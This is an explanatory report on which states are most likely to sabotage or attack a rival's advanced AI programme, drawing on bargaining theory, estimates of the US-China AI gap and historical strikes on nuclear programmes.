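# Which States Are Most Likely to Use Force to Stop a Rival's Advanced AI

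## What preventive escalation over AI means and who might attempt it

Preventive escalation over artificial intelligence (AI) is one state's use of sabotage, military force or war to stop another state from gaining, or from challenging, a commanding lead in AI. No state is publicly known to have attacked another to halt its AI development, and strategists disagree about who would go first. Some expect it to be the state that is losing the race. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, hold that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects", as quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. By contrast, in the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war unlikely, but more likely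 as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than as an attempt to prevent one.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different acts in mind. MAIM's proponents write about disabling AI projects, while Burdette and Demelash write about preventive war. It is quite possible that the trailing state is more likely to attempt sabotage and the leading state is more likely to start a war. Both sides also argue from scenarios. Since no attack has been observed that could test these scenarios, each side can at most rank the possibilities, and that ranking depends heavily on what the terms mean.

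### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is the use of force now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. A preemptive attack is the use of force against an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. The strategist Colin Gray distinguishes the two in a US Army War College monograph, *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007). In preemption, he writes, the enemy has already decided on war, and the attacker must either hit first or absorb the blow. Prevention is "a war of discretion", in which the attacker could wait but chooses not to because it fears the future balance of power. Gray adds a third category, precautionary war, in which the attacker has no firm conviction that a threat is growing and only suspects that one might appear some day.

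Writers on AI often use "preemptive" and "preventive" interchangeably. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as involving a constant danger of "preemptive action" and, a few lines later, quotes the proposal's own word, "preventive", for the same thing. The habit predates AI, and Gray traces some of it to Washington after the attacks of September 2001, when President George W. Bush promised to "act preemptively" even where the time and place of an enemy's attack remained uncertain, which describes prevention. Gray finds the same confusion in the American lawyer Elihu Root, who in 1914 extended the older rule, that a threat must leave no time for other measures, to threats still taking shape. Governments also have a motive to confuse the terms, since almost everyone accepts a right to preempt but many people dispute a right to prevent.

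If a rival's AI system would settle the contest soon after completion, a government's last useful chance to act comes before the system is finished, long before the rival orders any attack. To that government, striking then feels like preemption. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". But the rival in that example has not decided on war and may never do so. The strike is therefore preventive under the definitions above, however urgent it seems. An attack on the bare chance that a rival's programme might one day produce something dangerous would be closer to Gray's precautionary war.

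A government that has massed troops can remove the case for a preemptive attack by sending them home, but one that is building a powerful AI system can reassure its rivals only by giving the system up, because they fear the strength it would have in the future. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, meaning that a state that is growing stronger cannot believably promise not to use its future strength.

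### From sabotage to war

Escalation means a move to a more harmful or more open form of conflict. The lowest level consists of acts that the attacker hopes to hide or deny, such as sabotage of equipment and cyberattacks on the computers that train or run AI models. Assassination can also be covert, though it is more violent than most sabotage. The next level is open but limited strikes, such as air strikes on data centres or the industries that supply them, and the highest is war between the states.

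More harmful attacks are usually more overt, but not always. A cyberattack could damage an AI programme more than a single air strike and still leave the victim unsure whom to blame. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, treats this uncertainty as the central difficulty for deterrence. A large strike with bombs or missiles would be obvious, but a victim of sabotage may be unable to prove who did it, and the threat of retaliation is much less effective when nobody can be sure whom to retaliate against. A government therefore faces different risks at each level of escalation. Gray's general advice on preventive action was to prefer a raid to an invasion and occupation, which suggests that even an advocate of keeping preventive action available would consider the lower and middle levels first.

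The definition excludes peaceful obstruction. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences when data centres outside China offer Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The rule may slow a rival as much as sabotage would, but it uses no force. Theft is harder to classify. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer the most advanced AI if China builds it first. Such theft would leave the Chinese programme running, so it is espionage rather than preventive attack, even if the intrusion looked much like an attack to the people who discovered it.

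### What a rival would be afraid of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, a definition close to Burdette and Demelash's. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Most of the argument over preventive attack concerns whether AGI or superintelligence would give a state this advantage.

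AGI has no agreed threshold. Kreps and colleagues did not ask contributors to their edited volume to share a definition, and they note that most definitions include requirements that the tasks a system performs be valuable or important and that the system have some autonomy. Two hostile governments could disagree about whether the same model qualifies. CNAS allows that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, and Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before it arrives, when each side has to guess at the other's capabilities and may be wrong.

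Whether such a machine would bring dominance is even more contested. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that it suggests might motivate an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. It concludes that the race itself raises the risk of war between great powers. On those assumptions, no state could safely let a rival get there first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise traces the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage. How long the advantage is expected to last matters because a rival has a reason to wait if it expects to catch up in a year, but not if it expects never to catch up.

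CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring this advantage. To gain wealth or military power, a state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing them, and CNAS thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable. If so, a trailing state would have time for responses other than attack. But Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could prompt preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible.

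### Leader, trailing rival and outsider

The leader is the state with the most capable AI, at present the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. The trailing rival is a state close enough to the leader to compete for first place, at present China. Every other state is an outsider, with no realistic prospect of building the most capable AI. Outsiders include Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals; Britain and France, which have smaller ones; and rich countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany. Middle powers are outsiders with substantial wealth or influence, but less than a superpower's.

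"Trailing rival" describes China's capability better than its aims. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. The leader and the trailing state could also switch places. CNAS recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort, which would prepare them for a situation in which the United States leads but fears being overtaken. CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, only one has it, and both have it. A state would most naturally attack to prevent a monopoly in the second phase and to preserve one in the third.

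The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The first is the time since American models were at the level of today's Chinese models, and the second is the time China will need to reach today's American level. Published figures mostly measure the first. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, within a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May 2026. The gap was smaller for the next notable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of an American model from the previous December,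 and its cyber capabilities similar to those of one from February.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. But it trailed in a government test that simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Those tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind overall, and at least four.

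Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look far smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7%, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%. Months are the safer unit because these percentages depend on which tests go into them. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

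Recent evidence on how far China trails the United States in AI is mixed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on China, says Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is a Z.ai model that, according to an American developer, could build cyber exploits in September about as well as an American system from five months earlier. But The Business Times reports that American measures against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, and that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.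 A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is that China trails by about six months, somewhat less in cyber skills, and that the gap is more likely to widen than to close over the coming year if the new restrictions hold. It is less clear how much power a six-month lead gives, though Mowshowitz's remark that "the months are denser now" suggests it may be more than before.

### Motive and means

All the evidence bears on two questions: which state has the strongest motive to attack, and which has usable means of attacking with consequences it could bear. Much confusion comes from answering one as if it were the other.

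A government's motive for using force depends on what it expects to lose, how soon, and above all whether it believes the forecasts about AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will track American progress closely and competently. But it also reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. Chinese leaders who shared those doubts would have little reason to attack an American data centre, even if China were far behind.

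A state has the means for a preventive attack only if it can reach the target, do lasting damage and survive the response. If the target state has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, open war could harm the attacker more than the AI lead it set out to prevent. The United States, China and Russia all have this capability. A middle power without nuclear weapons may fear domination as much as they do but have no military option it could survive using. Cyberattack is a partial exception, because Chinese developers publish models that any government can download and run. One of these, Kimi K3, completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though the target was small and weakly defended.

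Mueller's three ways of averting an attack on an AI programme show that a state's means of attacking and its motive are separate questions. Hardening or concealing the facilities reduces the attacker's ability to strike, and threatening retaliation gives the attacker more to lose, but neither reduces the fear that motivates the attack. Reassurance, for example through transparency or an agreement to share the technology, addresses that fear but leaves the attacker's weapons in place.

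## What bargaining theory predicts for each position

Even a state with the motive and means to attack a rival's AI programme would usually do better to make a deal, because war inflicts losses on both sides that a deal would avoid. Bargaining theory starts from this observation and tries to explain why negotiations fail and lead to war. It identifies fairly clearly the conditions that make a preventive attack attractive, but its predictions about which state will attack are weaker and depend heavily on assumptions about who gains from peace.

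### Why rational states should be able to avoid war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can refuse to bargain and go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Both are better off with any of the many splits that give each of them more than $30.

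In general, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two states cA and cB, measured as shares of the good in dispute. Both then prefer peace to war whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. This range contains some deals as long as fighting costs anything. Fearon assumes only that there is one true probability of victory, that neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the two can divide the good.

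Several familiar explanations of war fail this test. The absence of a world government explains why nothing prevents a war, but not why two states would choose an outcome that is worse for both. A state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but that is not enough to explain war either, since a deal could bring the gain without the loss. Fear of decline is also not enough by itself. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and more later. An explanation based on decline must also show why the declining state would reject those concessions.

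Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is that states have private information and a reason to lie about it. If both states were certain of winning the $100, each would hold out for at least $80 and no split could satisfy both. Telling the truth may not solve this, because a rival has little reason to believe a claim of strength, and proving the claim can destroy the advantage, as Japan found before its war with Russia in 1904. A government with a new way into its rival's computer networks would face the same problem, since demonstrating it would show the rival what to repair.

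The other answer is the commitment problem, in which the states agree on the facts but cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. Fearon also allowed, with less conviction, that some goods might be impossible to divide, and first place in AI looks like one, particularly if it brings a decisive strategic advantage. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibility is a commitment problem too. If a war would give A the prize with probability p, the two states could avoid the war by holding a lottery with the same odds, but they fight because nothing would make the loser accept the result.

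### How a shift in power defeats every deal

In Fearon's account of preventive war, both states agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, understand each other's aims, and would like to avoid fighting. The declining state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect that rival to attack. Chinese leaders could be certain that the United States would never invade China and still fear that an American monopoly on AGI would force them to give way on trade, territory and alliances for as long as it lasted.

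Powell explains why no offer can remove that fear. Suppose a good yields a benefit in every period and either state can fight for permanent control of it. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer the declining state at least as much as it could expect from fighting now. The rising state can hand over all of today's benefit and promise a share of later benefits. But it can believably promise only so much, because once it is strong it can take a large share by force and will not settle for less. If today's benefit and the believable part of the promise are together worth less to the declining state than fighting now, it attacks. Both states would still prefer some peaceful divisions to war, but the rising state cannot bind itself to any of them.

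Let B be the value of the whole stream of benefits, δ the weight states give to the next period compared with this one, and M the amount the rising state could secure by fighting in the next period. If each period's benefit is worth 1, the most the rising state can credibly offer is 1 + δ(B − M). War follows if the declining state could get more than that by fighting today. Powell shows that this happens exactly when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save.

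When states are very patient, the declining state fights if s(1 − d) is greater than d, where s is the increase in the rising state's chance of victory and d is the fraction of the good that war destroys. If s is 0.4, the declining state would fight only if war destroyed less than about 29% of the good, and a nuclear war would destroy far more.

Writers on AI have drawn different conclusions from this argument. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might make promises of restraint believable, calls the difficulty the power shift problem and explains that a penalty that would deter the American government today might seem trivial to one that possessed powerful AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, holds that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of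 war before any state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash draw on the same literature and judge the probability low. The theory cannot settle this disagreement because the writers differ over whether AI would meet its condition for war.

Fearon does see a way to avoid war. A rising state can give away part of the source of its new strength, as European powers that gained territory sometimes did by letting their rivals make matching gains. In AI, this might mean sharing models or computing power. But the concession also shifts the balance of power, so the state making it may expect further demands from a stronger rival. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell analyses, states can manage this danger as long as small concessions cause only small changes in military strength. In Powell's version, bargaining is sure to fail only if a concession makes a state's chance of victory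 jump by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the disputed good that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the good, that jump is a quarter. This suggests that two governments could more easily agree to limit computing power in small, reciprocal steps than to a deal in which one of them stops just short of a decisive capability.

### The three positions in one example

The following example applies the argument to the leader, the trailing rival and an outsider. Suppose control of some good, such as influence over world affairs, is worth 1 a period. States value a benefit in the next period at nine-tenths of the same benefit today, so permanent control is worth 10. A state that is about to lose power can fight now, which is worth its chance of winning times 10, minus c, the harm it suffers from fighting. Or it can accept a deal that gives it at most 1 today and future benefits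 worth only what fighting would yield in the next period, or 0 if fighting would yield less. This follows Fearon's assumption that the risen state will demand everything its rival would not fight to keep. The numbers are arbitrary, and nobody can measure these quantities for the United States or China, so we can use the example to compare the positions but not to estimate the odds of an attack.

A trailing rival whose chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 gets 5 − c by fighting now, where c is the cost of fighting. If c is 1 or more, fighting later would be worth nothing, so waiting brings only the 1 that it receives today. It therefore attacks if c is below 4. A leader whose chance is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gets 9 − c by fighting now, and by the same reasoning it attacks if c is below 8. An outsider whose chance is about to fall from 0.1 to 0 gets 1 − c by fighting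 and 1 by waiting, so it never attacks at any positive cost. It may also hope that another threatened state will fight instead.

Both states lose the same 0.4, but the leader tolerates twice the cost of war that the trailing rival does. This is because the leader has more to win by fighting today and because, under Fearon's assumption, both states end up with nothing if war is costly and they wait. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Powell's test instead lets the declining state keep whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If war costs each state c, the trailing rival then attacks only if c is below about 1.6, and the leader only if c is below about 1.8.

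| Position | Chance of winning now | Chance after the shift | Attacks if c is below (Fearon's assumption) | Attacks if c is below (Powell's test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing rival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | about 1.6 |
| Leader | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 | about 1.8 |
| Outsider | 0.1 | 0 | never | never |

The leader still ranks first under Powell's test, but only slightly. Among very patient states the difference disappears, because Powell's condition then depends only on the size of the shift and how much war destroys. The model is therefore poor evidence that leading in itself makes a state more dangerous than its trailing rivals. The outsider's restraint also depends partly on the numbers chosen. With a discount factor of 0.95, the stream would be worth 20 and a 0.1 chance of winning it would be worth 2. Under Fearon's assumption, the outsider would then attack if its cost of war were below 1. It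 remains the least likely attacker because it has little chance of winning.

In bargaining theory, the state that is losing ground has the motive to attack. That is China if the American lead is growing, and the United States if China is catching up. The gap is more likely to widen than to close over the coming year, so under this theory China is currently more likely to have the motive. Only one of the two can actually be losing ground to the other, but governments act on forecasts, and pessimists in both capitals could each believe that their own country is about to fall behind.

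### Size, speed and permanence

A small decline in its chance of winning a war does not lead the trailing rival to attack. If that chance slips from 0.5 to 0.45, the rival can expect nearly as much from a war next period as from a war now, and by waiting it also gets today's benefit. It therefore never attacks, however little damage the war would do.

The speed of decline matters because the current period's benefit is the only concession the rising state can make without asking for trust. When decline is gradual, the rising state can make that concession many times while its rival is still strong enough to insist on it. If the trailing rival's chance of victory falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight periods, in equal steps of 0.05, it never attacks. Spreading the leader's fall from 0.9 to 0.5 over eight periods lowers the highest cost at which it would attack from 8 to 3.5. Some danger remains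 because a leader with a 0.9 chance of victory already expects nearly the whole good from fighting, and a rival can offer it little more than that in any one period.

The duration of a rival's weakness can matter as much as its size. At c = 1, the trailing rival gains 4 by fighting and, if its weakness is permanent, only 1 by waiting. Suppose instead that the weakness lasts three periods, during which the rival gets nothing, and that it then regains half the good forever. Half the stream is worth 5, or about 3.28 when discounted over four periods. Adding the 1 it receives today makes waiting worth about 4.28, so the rival prefers to wait. If the weakness lasted a fourth period, waiting would be worth only about 3.95, and the rival would prefer war. According to Patell and Guest, a rival might expect an American advantage to be temporary because it might catch up in AI or gain a strategic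 advantage outside AI.

But as the trailing rival recovers, the leader's relative power declines. In the last period before parity returns, the leader has a 0.9 chance of winning a war and expects that chance to fall to 0.5. If the cost of war is 1, the leader would gain 8 by fighting, compared with at most 5.5 by letting its rival recover. Expecting a lead to be temporary may therefore reduce the trailing rival's motive for war but increase the leader's. The trailing rival can wait safely only if something else restrains the leader, such as a higher cost of war. If it doubts this, it has a reason to attack at the start.

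Doubt about the forecast also weakens the case for attacking. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may be unsure about: whether AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the trailing rival sees only an even chance that its power will fall as predicted, and otherwise expects its position to stay the same, the highest cost at which it attacks drops from 4 to about 3.2. If it gives each of the three propositions an even chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. At those odds it never attacks, though that would change if its doubts went away.

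### Sabotage, higher stakes and divided governments

The example allows only war or submission, and its largest omission is sabotage that brings the saboteur only small losses. Suppose the trailing rival now has half the good and will lose all of it when the leader pulls ahead. Delaying that moment by one period is worth 0.45 to the rival. It would gain from any sabotage that brought it smaller losses than that and did not lead to war, even if its losses in a war would be far more than it could accept. The same delay would be worth 0.09 to an outsider with a tenth of the good. The finding that an outsider never attacks therefore applies to war, and is little guide to whether it would try a covert operation with small enough losses.

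In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models sabotage as a game between the United States and China. Root starts with a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

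Repetition does not help, although players who expect to meet again can often keep each other honest. Fearon gives a reason in a different setting, where two gunslingers would each prefer peace to a gunfight but could also shoot the other in the back. A player eliminated by the first act of cheating cannot punish it later. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including shared dangers, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, or systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The leader and the trailing rival both sabotage in these games, so the results do not show which would start.

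The example also assumes that nothing is worse than losing the good. Patell and Guest argue that a government that fears for its country's survival might accept a risk of nuclear war. The example can represent this fear by valuing subjection at −0.5 a period instead of 0, whether it follows defeat or submission. Under Fearon's assumption, the trailing rival then attacks at any cost below 6, up from 4. The outsider still does not attack, because its slim chance of escaping subjection through victory is worth no more than the one period of independence it gets by waiting.

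Powell describes another motive that the example leaves out, the expense of deterrence. A state may be able to deter its rival forever but find that doing so costs more than fighting one war to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". This motive can arise even when a state is not declining relative to its rival, and it would apply most obviously to a leader that had to guard its AI lead year after year.

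Finally, each state in the example is a single, rational actor that knows the odds. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that harms the country if victory would strengthen its own hold on power. Fearon set aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war or do not have to bear them, but accepted that they are an important cause of wars. Estimates of how much power AI will bring are so uncertain that error may matter more here than in most rivalries.

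### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Governments and companies choose whether to build advanced AI, and they can take the danger of attack into account. The example so far has left out this choice and treated the shift in power as if it came from economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power result from decisions to invest in military power. They find that if rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace prevails. In the example, if the leader knows that its rival's cost of attacking is below 4, it knows the rival will attack and has a reason not to start the programme. If the cost is above 4, the leader can go ahead and its rival will give way, so neither case ends in war.

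This result changes when states can hide their investment. A state may then be tempted to build in secret so that its rival finds out too late to stop it. The rival knows this, and so may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot tell from its size how capable the models inside are or how soon the next advance will come. Other things equal, the less a state's rivals can see of its programme, the more likely they are to attack it on suspicion, whether that state is the leader or the trailing rival.

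Secrecy also affects when a state attacks. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that can only imperfectly observe its rival's nuclear programme. Unless the two reach a deal, the observer watches the programme and attacks only when success seems imminent. Much then depends on chance, which affects both when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. The builder may finish before anyone notices. Suspicion may also cause a crisis, and the observer may attack a programme that was not close to success.

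Waiting until the last moment to attack suits AI less well than it suits nuclear weapons. Unlike a bomb programme, AGI development has no recognisable end point, so a government that intended to wait for the final stage might never be sure that the stage had begun. It could easily act too late. Fear of that could also lead it to attack early, which makes the "mistaken" wars that Bas and Coe describe a more serious worry for AI than for the bomb.

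Better intelligence does not necessarily solve the problem. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of Bas and Coe's work, reports that sabotage, improved intelligence and the ability to launch a preventive attack can all have counterintuitive effects. A measure that discourages one state from starting a nuclear programme may encourage another. One plausible reason is that a rival that can watch a programme closely, or slow it down, can put off an attack, which makes starting the programme less dangerous. The same could happen under MAIM. If a rival is confident in its ability to sabotage, a leader might be more willing to press on in the belief that open force is still far away.

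### Declining dominant states

The political scientist Dale Copeland makes the most direct prediction about who attacks. In a volume of *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, he argues that major wars are usually started by a dominant military power in decline. An opposing school, associated with A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin, expects the challenger to start the war as it draws level with the leader. Copeland objects that a state has no good reason to attack while it is still rising, because it can get more of what it wants, with smaller losses, by waiting. The example above supports his view, since the only states that attack in it are those about to lose ground.

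Copeland's conditions depend on the number of great powers. Where there are many, he expects a declining state to start a major war only if it has a significant military advantage, because the states it threatens can combine against it. Where there are only two, neither has a large ally to call on, so a declining state may attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. In both cases the danger grows if leaders see the decline as deep and inevitable. Copeland therefore counts economic strength and the resources a state could draw on in future, as well as military power. A state with the strongest army may still see its decline as inevitable if its rival's economy is larger and growing.

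For AI, this means that whether the trailing rival is likely to attack depends on the number of great powers. If only the United States and China matter, a China that expected to fall permanently behind could attack despite being second. If Russia, Britain, France, Japan and others could combine against an attacker, Copeland's theory predicts that China would not attack unless it had a clear military advantage. The United States would fit the theory in either system if it expected to lose its position for good, because it would be both dominant and declining. But a growing lead in AI would make it a rising power, and by Copeland's reasoning it should then wait. Outsiders fit the theory poorly in both systems, because they are not one of the two main powers in the first and lack the military superiority an attacker needs in the second.

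Copeland supports the theory with German decisions in both World Wars and with seven major wars before 1900. On his reading, a declining great power brought on all of these wars. The set of cases is small and covers wars between great powers, not sabotage or limited strikes. His nuclear-age evidence comes from early Cold War crises. He finds that the state that foresaw its own decline started the dangerous period in each crisis, but none ended in a major war.

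## Which states have attacked to stop a rival's rise

Copeland studied wars between great powers, which were rarely fought over a single technology. Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for AI, because the attacker fears something its rival has not finished building and can hope to stop it by destroying a few sites. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 in which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. When the two sides were not already at war, the attacker was always the stronger one.

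Many of the attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. A British commando raid on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway failed in 1942, and Allied bombing in November 1943 set the plant's production back by a few months. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. These attackers were already at war, so the cases are weak evidence about which states would start one. Peacetime attacks are better evidence, as are attacks that governments planned and then abandoned.

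### Attacks carried out

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was at war with Iran, whose air force had slightly damaged the reactor the year before. Israel had the stronger air force and, by most accounts, a nuclear arsenal. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and "this people would have been lost". Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, which made this fear more credible. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) calls the raid a classic preventive attack, since Israel struck years before Iraq could have used a bomb.

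Israel did the same to Syria in September 2007, bombing a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria had no nuclear weapons either. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, but Bush declined. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed the target, "no sweat", but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would bring "severe blowback". Israel, which was weaker than the United States but more threatened by Syria, then attacked. Few governments condemned the raid.

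The United States twice attacked Iraqi nuclear sites between its two wars with Iraq. In January 1993 it fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant, at least as much to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors as to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed a range of targets, only one of which seems to have mattered to the nuclear programme.

The attack on Iran was much larger. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but some of its uranium was close to weapons grade. More than a decade earlier Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had promised never to let his people "live in the shadow of annihilation". Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan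 on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

Eighteen months later, the attackers know less about Iran's programme than they did before. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90%, the level usually called weapons grade.

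On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Timeline* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists an attack on the Natanz enrichment plant on 21 March, a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. On 11 July Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that President Trump had declared the ceasefire over. Killing a head of state goes well beyond stopping a nuclear programme, so the 2026 war as a whole is a poor example of preventive attack. But the renewed attack on Natanz illustrates a general problem that the political scientist Levy raised in *Preventive War*, which is that the benefit of a strike may be too brief to justify the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years.

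Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and American bases, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Fuhrmann had named closure of the strait as a likely response years earlier, so it is unlikely to have surprised anyone in Washington. Foreseeable conventional retaliation is evidently not always enough to prevent an attack.

### Attacks considered and abandoned

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. That monopoly is the nearest historical equivalent of a state having sole possession of AGI with a rival close behind. Before the test, the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, though its army could have invaded Western Europe. Some influential Americans favoured a preventive attack, and Fuhrmann finds that such calls continued in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had the bomb.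 No American government ordered a preventive attack, although the threat was as serious as any in this record.

In the early 1960s American officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent it, and his options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. China was far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States still did not attack, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the expected military drawbacks. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

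The United States came closer to attacking North Korea in 1994, after the IAEA found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and the country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. William Perry, then US secretary of defense, said later that the US government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006, but in 1994 it could already have shelled Seoul with conventional artillery. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time.

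In all three American cases, the stronger state had a reason to attack and faced little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, but held back. Military superiority seems close to necessary for a peacetime attack, but far from sufficient.

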